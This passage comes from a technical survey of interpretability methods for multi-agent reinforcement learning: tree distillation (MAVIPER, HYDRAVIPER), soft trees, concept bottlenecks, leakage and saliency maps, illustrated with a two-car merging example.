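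When only one agent used a depth-6 tree, MAVIPER kept the team's performance above 75 per cent of the experts' level in all three tasks. This test is lenient because expert teammates can compensate for a weak tree. When whole teams used trees, MAVIPER did significantly better than IVIPER at every depth in cooperative navigation, but had a clear advantage in only two settings in predator-prey. The largest difference appeared when defenders using depth-4 trees faced a range of adversaries. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 33 per cent for IVIPER's.

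The features the trees use suggest a reason for this difference. Milani and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the defenders' depth-4 trees, averaged over five training runs. Under MAVIPER, one defender's tree mostly tested features of the first target, and the other's mostly tested features of the second. Under IVIPER, both trees concentrated on the real target, which leaves the other target exposed and makes it easier for the adversary to work out which is real. An engineer would have to compare the two defenders' trees to see the division of labour under MAVIPER.

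### Faster trees for larger teams

MAVIPER is slow. It took 21,189 seconds, nearly six hours, to produce trees for three agents in cooperative navigation, a toy environment. Chen and colleagues argue that speed matters for human oversight, because people who find a fault in a policy need to correct it and produce new trees quickly. Their method, HYDRAVIPER, goes back to training each tree separately and handles coordination through the choice of training data.

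It does so by giving all members of a team the same weights. For a team $\ell$, let $\bar{Q}_\ell$ be the average of its members' Q-values and $\bar{V}_\ell$ the average of their values. The weight is

$$l_\ell(x) = \bar{V}_\ell(x) - \min_{a_\ell} \bar{Q}_\ell(x, a_\ell, a_{-\ell})$$

where $a_\ell$ is a joint action of the whole team and $a_{-\ell}$ is what the networks of agents outside the team would do. The minimum therefore covers cases where several teammates go wrong at once.

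The ramp shows how this differs from the earlier weights. Suppose A and B share one score, which is 10 for a safe merge, −30 if A accelerates and B does not yield, and 2 if A waits, whatever B does. The networks would have A accelerate and B yield. If MAVIPER's average treats the other car's two actions as equally likely, the weights for this moment are:

| Method | Weight for A's tree | Weight for B's tree |
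|---|---|---|
| IVIPER | 8 | 40 |
| MAVIPER | 4 | 20 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 40 | 40 |

IVIPER gives this moment a low weight in A's tree because, as long as B yields, the worst A can do is wait. It gives the moment a high weight in B's tree because B can cause a near-collision by holding its speed. MAVIPER halves both weights in this example and relies on growing the trees jointly to coordinate them. HYDRAVIPER gives the moment equal weight in both trees.

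HYDRAVIPER saves time in three further ways.

- **Adaptive rollouts.** A rollout is one run of the simulation. HYDRAVIPER discards situations in which the team's actions make almost no difference, and in the next round it runs only about as many simulations as it needs to replace them. The rest of the budget goes to later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form and get into more realistic situations.
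- **Bandit selection.** A hundred rounds of training produce a hundred candidate sets of trees, and testing all of them thoroughly would waste time on the bad ones. HYDRAVIPER tests each candidate a few times and then keeps testing whichever has the highest value of $\hat{\mu} + \sqrt{c \ln B / n}$. Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the candidate's average score so far, $n$ the number of tests it has had, $B$ the total number of tests and $c$ a constant. The second term favours candidates with few tests. With 5,000 tests in total, each candidate gets 18 at the start, and the remaining 3,200 go mostly to the promising ones.
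- **Clustering.** To keep the number of joint actions manageable, HYDRAVIPER can split a large team into groups of agents that are likely to affect one another, such as neighbouring junctions. Splitting seven junctions into two groups cut the number of joint actions for the largest group from 1,944 to 72 and the running time by a fifth, with no loss in performance.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two of the particle-world tasks and on simulated traffic lights along two real roads, one in Cologne with three junctions and one in Ingolstadt with seven. All trees had a maximum depth of 4. Lower scores are better except in physical deception. The brackets give the time needed to produce the trees.

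| Task and measure | Network | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 (2,445 s) | 144.4 (21,189 s) | 144.5 (206 s) |
| Physical deception, reward | 8.2 | 6.9 (2,017 s) | 7.7 (11,782 s) | 7.7 (1,174 s) |
| Cologne, queue | 18.9 | 22.1 (33,841 s) | 25.9 (37,504 s) | 16.7 (13,652 s) |
| Ingolstadt, queue | 23.0 | 21.5 (75,710 s) | 24.3 (52,317 s) | 19.8 (11,204 s) |

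In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER took about a hundredth of MAVIPER's time, but its trees were no better than MAVIPER's, and their penalty was 18 per cent above the network's. In the traffic tests, MAVIPER had the longest average queues in both cities, so its advantage in the particle world did not carry over. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees kept queues 14 per cent shorter than the network they had copied.

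A tree can outperform the network it copies because the method selects trees for their performance, whether or not they match the network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found this with a single agent in a moon-landing game, where the tree scored 233 and the network 149. They suspect that the simpler tree generalised better because the network was overfitted.

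The Ingolstadt result is probably the best evidence so far that small trees can replace a team of networks in a road-like setting. But its agents are traffic lights that choose a signal phase every 20 seconds. A merging car has to react much faster, and it has to respond to drivers who are also responding to it.

### Does the tree act or only explain?

Chen and colleagues intend their trees to control the lights, so each tree is its own explanation. If a city kept the network in control and used the tree only to explain it, the shorter queues would be a bad sign, because they would mean that the tree and the network sometimes choose different actions.

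VIPER and its successors therefore use a post-hoc method to derive a tree from a trained network, but the explanation is implicit once the tree replaces the network. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that others class VIPER as post-hoc, but say they use it to produce intrinsically interpretable policies for deployment. Saulières lists MAVIPER under surrogate models, which fits how the method works but not its developers' aim of deploying the trees.

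For a tree that only explains, the usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the network:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{tree}}(s) = \pi_{\text{network}}(s)\}$$

The sum counts the agreements over a set $S$ of situations. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured agreement for several kinds of surrogate on two Atari games. One surrogate matched its network in 82.9 per cent of situations but played badly. A tree for the other game matched its network in only 54.7 per cent of situations but outscored the network. That tree would be a reasonable player but a poor explanation of the network.

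High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports that one of its networks for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout the recorded play. A tree with a single leaf copies such a network perfectly but gives no reason for the action.

A surrogate can have faults that the network lacks. The starting position that defeated the toy Pong tree did not defeat the network it was copied from, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault the network didn't have. Likewise, as Bastani and colleagues point out, the network might still lose from some other position, even though the repaired tree has been proven never to lose.

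### Trees that only software can read

More recent work on teams has put formally verifying policies ahead of making them easy to read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to copy the networks of simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. With five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9 per cent of situations. Each tree had about 1,800 tests.

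The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is in a system with random elements. PRISM confirmed 16 of 18 desired properties, including all five safety limits. The calculated probability of any collision in an episode was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit.

This result applies to the model of the trees, and Farooq and Iqbal examine how far it carries over to the networks. Their worst-case formula adds 2.1 per cent disagreement for each of 200 steps, which gives an upper bound of 4.2 on the collision probability. This bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1, so they ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent. The match was looser for capturing all three targets, with a probability of 43.8 per cent in PRISM and a rate of 48.2 per cent for the networks. The trees and networks disagreed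 mostly when several drones were close enough to exchange messages, so the trees are least accurate in the interactions that most need explaining.

One of their safety margins is also wrong. For seven drones, they estimate that errors in the collision figures could reach 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. They write that the total would stay well below the 1 per cent limit, but the error alone would exceed it.

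Even if the networks must be simulated to confirm the result, the trees let an engineer trace the conditions that lead to a collision. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the few branches that end near a collision, which gives pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that a person could inspect.

Pruning can also make a large tree readable. Ringer and Tokic remove branches in batches and rerun the policy after each batch to check its score. In a version of the moon-landing game with continuous controls, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The score did not fall steadily, and an intermediate tree with 121 leaves scored only 136.8. They tested only single agents. In a team, removing a rare branch from one agent's tree could also change which situations another agent encounters, so each cut would require rerunning the whole team.

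### Features and readers

A short tree is readable only if its features mean something. One of Qian and Zhao's Ms. Pac-Man trees first tests whether "Feature 12" is at most 14,173.283. A network computed that feature from the screen image, and they acknowledge that it has no explicit meaning, so a reader can follow the branch without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

Designing meaningful features takes work. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees only the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, fidelity was 78.2 per cent. It rose to 97.9 per cent with features they designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range. A car's tree would need a feature such as "gap in metres", which another network would have to estimate from camera or radar data. That network would still be opaque, and if it misjudged the gap, the tree's explanation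 for accelerating would be clear but false.

For teams, useful features would also describe what the other agents are about to do. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a language model to write a policy tree for a two-player cooking game. One part of the tree infers what the partner is doing, and another chooses the agent's action. In one kitchen, a review of the tree found a branch that made the agent pick up a dish too early. After repairs to this and other branches, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7. On the ramp, such a tree could make explicit the assumption that B will yield, which is implicit in A's network.

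Neither Milani and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their trees with human readers. Both use limited depth as a proxy for readability, and Chen and colleagues evaluate only performance and computing time. Ringer and Tokic say that the number of leaves is also only a proxy and that user studies are still needed, since a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

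*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested explanations of single agents with 231 online participants. They predicted an agent's actions more accurately from a tree than from a description in words, but rated one of the two written versions as more useful than the tree. An investigator needs the tree's accuracy, even though a passenger might well prefer a written description.

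Predicting what a team will do is harder. Seven trees of depth 4, as in Ingolstadt, can together contain 105 tests. Each agent's action changes what the others observe next, so a reader would have to trace all seven trees again at every step.

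## Can a policy be made readable while it is being trained?

MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER both need a trained network to copy. Other methods train a readable policy directly from reward. *MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds a team's policies from small trees with soft branches. Another design, the concept bottleneck, keeps a neural network but makes it first estimate a set of meaningful quantities, then choose its action from those estimates alone.

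In both designs the readable part also chooses the actions, so there is no separate network for it to misrepresent. It is still uncertain how much of the readable part a person can understand.

### Splitting a team's value among its members

MIXRTs relies on value decomposition, a common way to train a team that receives one shared reward. The training program computes a joint Q-value, $Q_{tot}$, for the team's combined action from individual Q-values that it learns for each agent. Agent $i$'s value, $Q_i$, depends only on its own history and action $a_i$. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest $Q_i$. This works only if these separate choices together form the team's best joint action.

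VDN (value-decomposition networks) ensures this with a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(a_i)$$

Whatever raises one agent's value raises the total by the same amount. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that also takes in the state of the whole scene, and requires only that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

so that the total never falls when an individual value rises. QMIX can represent more situations than VDN, but an engineer cannot read off from its mixing network how much each agent's value counted.

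Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the ramp's scores exactly. Suppose again that A and B share a score of 10 if A accelerates and B yields, −30 if A accelerates and B holds its speed, and 2 if A waits. Under VDN, B's choice must change the total by the same amount whatever A does. On the ramp, it changes the score by 40 if A accelerates and by nothing if A waits. If the agents try all four combinations equally often during training, the closest-fitting sum assigns 0 to the safe merge and 12 to A waiting while B yields, so A would wait even when B yields. QMIX has a similar difficulty because it cannot represent accelerating as better than waiting when B yields but worse when B holds its speed.

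The cars can avoid this problem if car A sees car B slow down before choosing, because A's value for accelerating can then depend on what it saw. Training can also focus on cases where B yields. In both cases, A's Q-value still depends on B's usual behaviour, which a readable formula would omit, as a readable tree does.

### Trees with soft branches

A training program cannot easily improve an ordinary decision tree in small steps, because a slight change to a threshold usually changes no decisions at all. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. In MIXRTs, the probability of going left at node $j$ is

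$$p_j = \sigma(w_o^{\,j}\, o + w_h^{\,j}\, h + b^{\,j})$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $h$ is a summary of the past, and $w_o$, $w_h$ and $b$ are learned. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability of going right is $1 - p_j$. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives $P^l$, the probability of reaching leaf $l$. Each leaf holds a learned number $\theta^l$, and the tree's output is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

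$$h_{\text{new}} = \sum_l P^l\, \theta^l$$

A learned weight for each action then turns this output into Q-values.

Suppose car A has one soft tree of depth 2. The first node mainly weighs the size of the gap and sends the observation left with probability 0.73. The left-hand node mainly weighs B's change in speed and sends it left again with probability 0.9, while the right-hand node splits evenly. The leaves have probabilities of about 0.66, 0.07, 0.135 and 0.135. If the first leaf holds 1 and the others hold −1, the output is 0.31. With weights of 10 for accelerating and 4 for waiting, the Q-values are 3.1 and 1.3, so A accelerates. A negative output would have made waiting the better choice. All four leaves contributed to the result, so an engineer can't explain it by following a single path, as they could with an ordinary tree.

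In their main experiments Liu and colleagues give each agent 32 trees of depth 3 and add up their contributions:

$$Q_i(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{32} h_k\, w_{k,a}$$

The 32 outputs $h_k$ also serve as the agent's memory, because they enter every test at the next step.

A further 16 trees combine the individual values into the team's value. They take in each agent's Q-value and the state of the whole scene, and they produce positive weights that add up to 1:

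$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, Q_i$$

Liu and colleagues interpret a larger $W_i$ as a larger contribution to the team. These weights are easier to read than QMIX's mixing network and more informative than VDN's plain sum, which weights every agent equally.

They also offer a proof that positive weights make the agents' separate choices agree with the team's best joint action. But the proof assumes fixed weights, while the trees compute them partly from the Q-values. Suppose one agent's value rises from 1 to 2 while its teammate's stays at 10, and this raises the first agent's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the teammate's from 0.8 to 0.5. The total then falls from 8.2 to 6. The method may still work well in practice, but the guarantee does not follow from the equations.

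### How well soft trees play

Liu and colleagues tested MIXRTs mainly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. An agent observes features such as the distance, position and health of units within its sight. The table gives the mean percentage of battles won on three hard maps, with the standard deviation, over eight training runs.

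| Individual values and mixing | 5 marines against 6 | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side | 8 marines against 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, VDN | 74.0 ± 8.4 | 82.0 ± 8.1 | 75.8 ± 14.0 |
| Recurrent network, mixing trees | 69.2 ± 15.4 | 87.9 ± 5.0 | 78.9 ± 10.4 |
| Soft trees, mixing trees (MIXRTs) | 71.9 ± 12.7 | 84.0 ± 11.8 | 84.8 ± 9.2 |

MIXRTs had a win rate 9 points higher than the recurrent network with VDN when eight marines faced nine, and 2 points lower when five faced six. Results varied so much between runs that neither difference is firm evidence of a better method. Still, the table suggests that replacing the recurrent network with trees does little to reduce the win rate in these battles.

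When each agent learned alone, without the mixing step, both the soft trees from earlier work and the new recurrent trees performed clearly worse than MIXRTs.

### Reading 32 trees

A tree of depth 3 has seven tests, so an agent's 32 trees have 224. Each test weighs every feature of the observation and 32 unnamed memory values. By comparison, HYDRAVIPER's tree for a traffic light has at most 15 tests, each involving a single feature. All the agents in a MIXRTs team share one set of trees, so the reader has only one set to study. But the set cannot be reduced to a few trees, because training then becomes unstable.

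Liu and colleagues present MIXRTs as simpler than QMIX because it has about half as many learned parameters. But it has more parameters than VDN on six of the eight maps they list, and even the smallest version has 20,880, too many for anyone to take in at a glance.

A single node can make sense on its own. In a battle of three marines against three, one node gave the most weight to the agent's own health and two features of a particular enemy, including whether it was visible. High values led towards a leaf that favoured attacking that enemy, and low values towards one that favoured moving west. An engineer could check this node against the tactics of the game, but the agent's action comes from all 32 trees together.

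Liu and colleagues summarise the trees by calculating an importance score for each feature. They multiply the feature's weight in each test just above the leaves by the probability of reaching that test, then add up the results. To check the scores, they set some features to zero at every step and let the agents play on. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

| Features hidden | 3 marines a side: least important | 3 marines a side: most important | 5 against 6: least important | 5 against 6: most important |
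|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 5 per cent | 100 | 83.5 | 49.0 | 13.4 |
| 10 per cent | 96.8 | 63.8 | 41.8 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 82.2 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 0 |

The scores clearly pick out features that matter more. They are less reliable for deciding which features an explanation can leave out, since the five marines won nearly a quarter fewer battles when the "least important" 5 per cent were hidden. In this game, a unit's features are all zero when it is dead or out of sight, so hiding an enemy's features by setting them to zero may mislead the agent instead of merely withholding information. This may explain some of the lost battles.

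Liu and colleagues also ran a user study. They showed participants the credit weights next to still frames from the battles, but left out the trees because they considered the features too numerous for non-experts. Twenty people rated how helpful the weights were on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. MIXRTs averaged 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00, and participants needed the least time for MIXRTs. This is good evidence that the weights match what people think they see in a battle, but it doesn't show that the weights are faithful or that anyone can follow the trees.

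Like a centralised critic, the weights also help to explain only how training valued the agents. In one battle, a unit that had fallen behind its team had a weight of 0.16, while two units in the fight had 0.23, which looks sensible. The weights do not explain why a particular unit attacked, because no agent uses them to choose an action. The trees compute them from the state of the whole scene, which is available only during training.

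NA²Q (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023) is a related design that uses a neural attention additive model. An additive model's output is a sum of separate parts, so a reader can see what each part added. NA²Q also uses value decomposition to explain behaviour through the credit each agent receives.

### Acting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck builds meaningful features into the policy by splitting the network into two parts. The first part, $g$, turns the agent's history state $h$ into a list of concepts, and the second part, $f$, turns the concepts into Q-values:

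$$Q = f(g(h))$$

For car A, the concepts might be the gap in metres, B's change in speed and the probability that B will yield.

The idea comes from image classification. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the example of a model that looks for findings such as narrowed joint spaces and bone spurs in a knee scan, then uses them to grade arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with the grade can check the findings one by one.

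In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this approach for MARL. Their agents defend a goal in a game of tag while scripted attackers try to reach it. The researchers chose five concepts: whether an attacker is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each attacker. During training, a program computes the true value of each concept, and the network learns from both reward and a penalty for estimating these values wrongly.

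The study compared two kinds of bottleneck. A hard model acts on the concepts alone. A soft model also has a residual, a set of unnamed values that can carry information the concepts leave out. In simulated games with two robots a side, hard models won 83 per cent of the time, soft models 51 per cent and ordinary networks 19 per cent. With five a side, the figures were 78, 32 and 31 per cent. The soft models had only three of the five concepts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the residual.

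In this game, making the policy readable improved it. But the researchers chose concepts that cover what a defender needs to know, and the labels gave the network guidance that the ordinary network did not get. The results also come from only two training runs per model.

Grupen trained similar bottlenecks in video games that involve cooking, capturing flags and cleaning a river. The objective was

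$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much accurate concepts count relative to reward. Up to $\lambda = 0.5$, the agents earned about as much as agents with ordinary networks. Performance fell at values above 0.75, and in most of the games it collapsed to zero at 5 or more, because training was then devoted almost entirely to accurate concepts.

With these methods, someone has to choose the concepts and find a way to label them. A traffic simulator can supply the gap and B's speed directly. The label for "B will yield" would have to come from what B did next, and would be valid only for drivers like those in the training data.

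### Correcting a concept by hand

A bottleneck allows a direct test of whether a concept affects the agent's actions. While the policy runs, a researcher overwrites one estimate, leaves everything else unchanged and watches what the agent does. Suppose A accelerates when it estimates that B will yield with probability 0.95. If the researcher changes the probability to 0.1 and A waits, the estimate was part of the reason for accelerating. If A accelerates anyway, either the concept played no part or the same information influenced the action some other way.

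Zabounidis and colleagues used this test to check the names of their concepts. When they fixed the strategy concept at "left", the defenders moved to the side they would need to cover against attackers coming from the left. When they set the range concept to indicate an attacker within reach, the defenders tried to tag far more often. The names therefore describe how the network uses these concepts, and the defenders' responses are stronger evidence of this than accurate concept estimates alone.

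The researchers then ran the policies on four small wheeled robots without further training. The hard model's wins fell from 83 to 25 per cent, and its concept estimates became much less accurate. To find out whether bad estimates were the cause, they corrected them during play:

| Concepts corrected | Games won by the hard model |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Range, strategy and target | 20% |
| Range, target, orientation and position | 60% |
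| Orientation and position | 80% |
| All five | 95% |

Correcting every concept restored the policy, so most of the errors came from perceiving the scene rather than from deciding what to do. These two sources of error are harder to separate in an ordinary network. With 20 games per condition, the drop from 25 to 20 per cent is a difference of one game and is not meaningful. The larger difference, between 80 and 60 per cent, suggests that correcting two additional concepts can reduce wins. For the soft model, correcting its three concepts reduced wins from 10 per cent to zero.

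In Grupen's cooking game, overwriting concepts showed how agents worked together. Some pairs divided the labour, with one agent fetching tomatoes while the other served soup. Overwriting everything an agent estimated about its partner made these pairs' reward collapse. Other pairs cooked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change made no difference. Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the cooperating agents depended almost entirely on which way the partner was facing. New agents trained without that concept relied on whether the partner was holding soup.

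Overwriting can also disrupt a network simply by giving it a value it has never encountered. Grupen checked for this by inserting orientations that the agents had often estimated during normal play. The reward still fell, which makes it more likely that the agents depended on the concept.

### Information that slips past the names

A concept estimate can also encode information about something other than the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose A's estimate of the gap is 12.0 metres when the road behind B is clear and 12.1 when a lorry is following. The second part of the network could learn to use the decimal as a signal for the lorry. A reader would see a gap of 12 metres in both cases and find no reason for the different actions.

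Replacing the estimates with true values removes such signals, so a large drop in performance would suggest the network had relied on them. When Grupen did this for every concept in the river-cleaning game, reward fell slightly. There was probably some leakage, but not enough to make the concepts misleading as a whole.

Leakage tends to be worse when each concept is a list of numbers rather than a single number. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares several bottleneck designs for classification on one training run. It measures leakage as how much more a concept's estimate reveals about the answer than its true value does. The score was 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list. A third design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't prove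 that the concepts explain the output.

Leakage can also make correct information harmful. Suppose A's network overestimates gaps by 3 metres in the rain, and its residual carries a signal for rain that leads the second part to subtract 3, so the two errors cancel out. If an engineer corrects the estimate from 15 metres to 12, the second part still subtracts 3 and treats the gap as 9, so A waits when it could have merged.

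Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study this problem in image classification. Earlier work had proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless: that the residual holds all the relevant information missing from the concepts, and that each concept's information stays in its own estimate. Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can still increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

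They also trained bottlenecks with residuals to identify 200 species of birds from photographs. One version had extra training to perform well once all 50 of its concepts were correct. Correcting every concept helped it on average. But when the researchers corrected concepts one at a time in random order, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections in 91 per cent of the sequences, though the increases in error were small. Penalising such setbacks during training reduced the share of affected sequences to 51 per cent.

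The figures come from still images and do not carry over to traffic, but the concern still applies. An engineer or safety driver would have time to correct only one or two concepts, and each correction might produce a combination of values the network had not been trained on. The tag robots may have run into this problem, although Zabounidis and colleagues suggest other causes, such as more collisions.

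### Concepts that nobody chose

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, do without human labels. Their method, ELV, discovers its own concepts while the agents learn to cooperate. It works in six steps:

1. Each agent updates a history state of 64 numbers from its latest observation, its last action and its previous history state.
2. From this state it computes 16 concept slots. Each slot $k$ has two lists of 16 numbers, $c_k^+$ for the concept being present and $c_k^-$ for it being absent.
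3. A gate $p_k$ between 0 and 1 blends the two lists: $c_k = p_k c_k^+ + (1 - p_k)\, c_k^-$.
4. An encoder compresses the concepts of all the agents into a shared context $z$ of 32 numbers. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the state of the whole scene from $z$, which pushes the concepts to retain useful information.
5. Each concept receives two attention weights. The weight $\alpha_k$ depends on how well the concept matches $z$. The weight $\beta_k$ depends on how well it matches $z$ when paired with the concepts of teammates.
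6. The agent adds up its weighted concepts and computes its Q-values from the sum:

$$Q_i(a) = w_a \cdot \sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k)\, c_k + b_a$$

A value-decomposition method such as QMIX or VDN then combines the agents' values during training. Another decoder is trained to reconstruct each agent's observation from its concepts, which keeps the concepts tied to what the agent sees. To encourage exploration, the agents also receive a bonus reward for reaching situations in which the next concepts are hard to predict.

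The last formula is a sum, so an engineer could calculate exactly how much each concept added to each action's value. The attention weights alone don't show this. Suppose one concept has a combined weight of 0.6, and its list has scores of 10 for accelerating and 0 for waiting. It adds 6 to the value of accelerating and nothing to waiting. A second concept has a weight of 1.2 and scores of 3 for both actions. It would rank first by weight, but it adds 3.6 to each action and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

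Sun and colleagues tested ELV on StarCraft battles and on a foraging game in which players must combine their skill levels to collect food. Over five training runs, ELV matched the best methods on easy battle maps and beat the others on the hardest ones. On two of the hardest maps, VDN won almost no battles by itself but reached high win rates when it used ELV for the individual values. On another, ELV won over 90 per cent of battles but did much worse without the exploration bonus. Part of its advantage therefore comes from better exploration, which is not directly related to readability.

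### What the agents must send one another

The shared context creates a practical problem because the encoder needs every agent's concepts, and Sun and colleagues use the encoder when the agents act as well as during training. The weight $\beta_k$ also depends on teammates' concepts. Each agent still picks its own action, but it cannot compute its Q-values from its own observations alone. As the equations stand, every agent would have to send 256 numbers to its teammates at each step.

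ELV therefore does not use decentralised execution in the usual sense, and comparisons with methods that do are uneven. In one foraging test, Sun and colleagues reduced how far the players could see. ELV's results barely changed, while those of MA²E, a method that tries to infer what other agents know, became much worse at the two shorter ranges. Sun and colleagues credit ELV's concept-based representation. A simpler explanation is that players using ELV receive information from teammates who can see other parts of the grid. Sun and colleagues tested ELV without the exploration bonus, the reconstruction of observations or the interaction between concepts, but never without the shared context, so their tests cannot show which explanation is right.

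On a road, A would need a fast and reliable radio link to B, and B would have to run the same system, because a human driver sends no concepts. Investigators would also need recordings from both cars, because B's concepts affect how much weight A gives to its own. A's dependence on B would at least leave a record they could examine.

### What ELV's concepts mean

Sun and colleagues name ELV's concept slots after training, by measuring how much the reconstruction of each part of the observation changes when a concept changes slightly. A matching procedure then pairs each part of the observation with a different concept. In battles of three stalkers against five zealots, this named 11 of the 16 slots, including "enemy unit 1 tracking", "self-state" and "movement direction".

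The slots are built into the policy, so that part of the explanation is intrinsic, but the names are post-hoc. The matching procedure may also make them look tidier than they are, because it has to give every part of the observation its own concept, even if several concepts respond to that part or none responds strongly. The names are vaguer than those in the tag game. "Enemy unit 1 tracking" tells the reader which input the slot responds to, but not whether the enemy is weak, close or about to attack.

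One recording supports that slot's name. The slot's activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose when the enemy came back, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. However, the recording covers only one agent in one battle.

The researchers also fixed one gate at a time at 0 or 1 and had the agents play ten battles. With no gate fixed, the agents won every battle.

| Slot's assigned name | Wins with gate at 0 | Wins with gate at 1 |
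|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Self-state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy unit 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy unit 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Several slots clearly matter to the policy, since the agents lost almost every battle without them. The results show less clearly what the slots mean. All five enemies are the same type of unit, yet the agents lost every battle when the gate for enemy 3 was fixed at 0, and only three in ten when the gate for enemy 5 was. Enemy 3 may have had a special position in these battles, or its slot may carry information about much more than enemy 3.

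ELV's bottleneck does little to keep such information out, because its slots hold 256 numbers in total, four times as many as the history state they come from. The usual test for leakage, which replaces a predicted concept with its true value, isn't available either, because nobody defined ELV's concepts and so they have no true values.

Sun and colleagues also use the interaction scores to measure how much one agent depends on another. In a battle with three agents, the first agent's dependence on a teammate that was chasing an enemy rose from about 0.5, an even split, at the start to 0.541. They interpret this as the first agent supporting the teammate attacking the key target. The change is small, and they did not test whether the first agent would have acted differently without the increase.

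A more informative experiment would switch off the slot for one enemy and record where the agents move and whom they attack. If the slot is named correctly, the agents should stop responding to that enemy and treat the others as before. Zabounidis and colleagues ran this kind of check when they fixed the strategy concept and recorded where the defenders went, but Sun and colleagues report only how often the agents won.

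## What can be read from inside a network after training?

Concept bottlenecks and soft trees have to be in place before training begins, but an engineer can still examine an ordinary network after training. Some tools mark the inputs that an action depended on. Others examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes between its input and output.

### Changing one input at a time

A saliency map scores each input by how strongly the network's output depends on it. When the input is an image, software can draw these scores as a heat map. A driving policy often receives a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, in which case the map has a score for each entry.

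The gradient method computes the derivative $\partial z/\partial x_j$, where $z$ is the score the network gives to an action and $x_j$ is one input. This derivative is the rate at which the score changes when the input changes very slightly. The perturbation method replaces $x_j$ with a different value, runs the network again and records how much the score changes.

Suppose car A's network scores accelerating as

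$$z = 0.5\,\min(g, 12) + 2d - 0.1v$$

where $g$ is the gap in front of B in metres, $d$ is how hard B is braking in metres per second squared, and $v$ is the speed of a lorry further back in metres per second. Waiting always scores 8. A observes a gap of 15, braking of 3 and a lorry speed of 20, so accelerating scores $6 + 6 - 2 = 10$ and A accelerates.

| Input | Gradient | Value changed to | New score | A's action |
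|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 15 m | 0 | 5 m | 6.5 | Wait |
| B's braking, 3 m/s² | 2 | 0 m/s² | 4 | Wait |
| Lorry's speed, 20 m/s | −0.1 | 0 m/s | 12 | Accelerate |

The gradient method assigns the gap no importance, because extra room beyond 12 metres no longer changes the score. Yet A would wait if the gap were 5 metres. The perturbation method finds this only because someone tried 5 metres, and would have found nothing with 13. Perturbation can also create scenes that never occur in training, such as a lorry standing still in fast traffic, and the network's score for such a scene may mean very little.

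Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied perturbation to agents that play video games from the screen image. They blurred one small patch at a time, since covering it with a grey square would add edges that weren't there. For each patch they computed

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(x) - z_a(x')\big)^2$$

where $x'$ is the blurred image and the sum covers all actions. In the ramp example this gives 18 for B's braking, about 6.1 for the gap and 2 for the lorry. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the map wouldn't show that the lorry's speed counted against accelerating.

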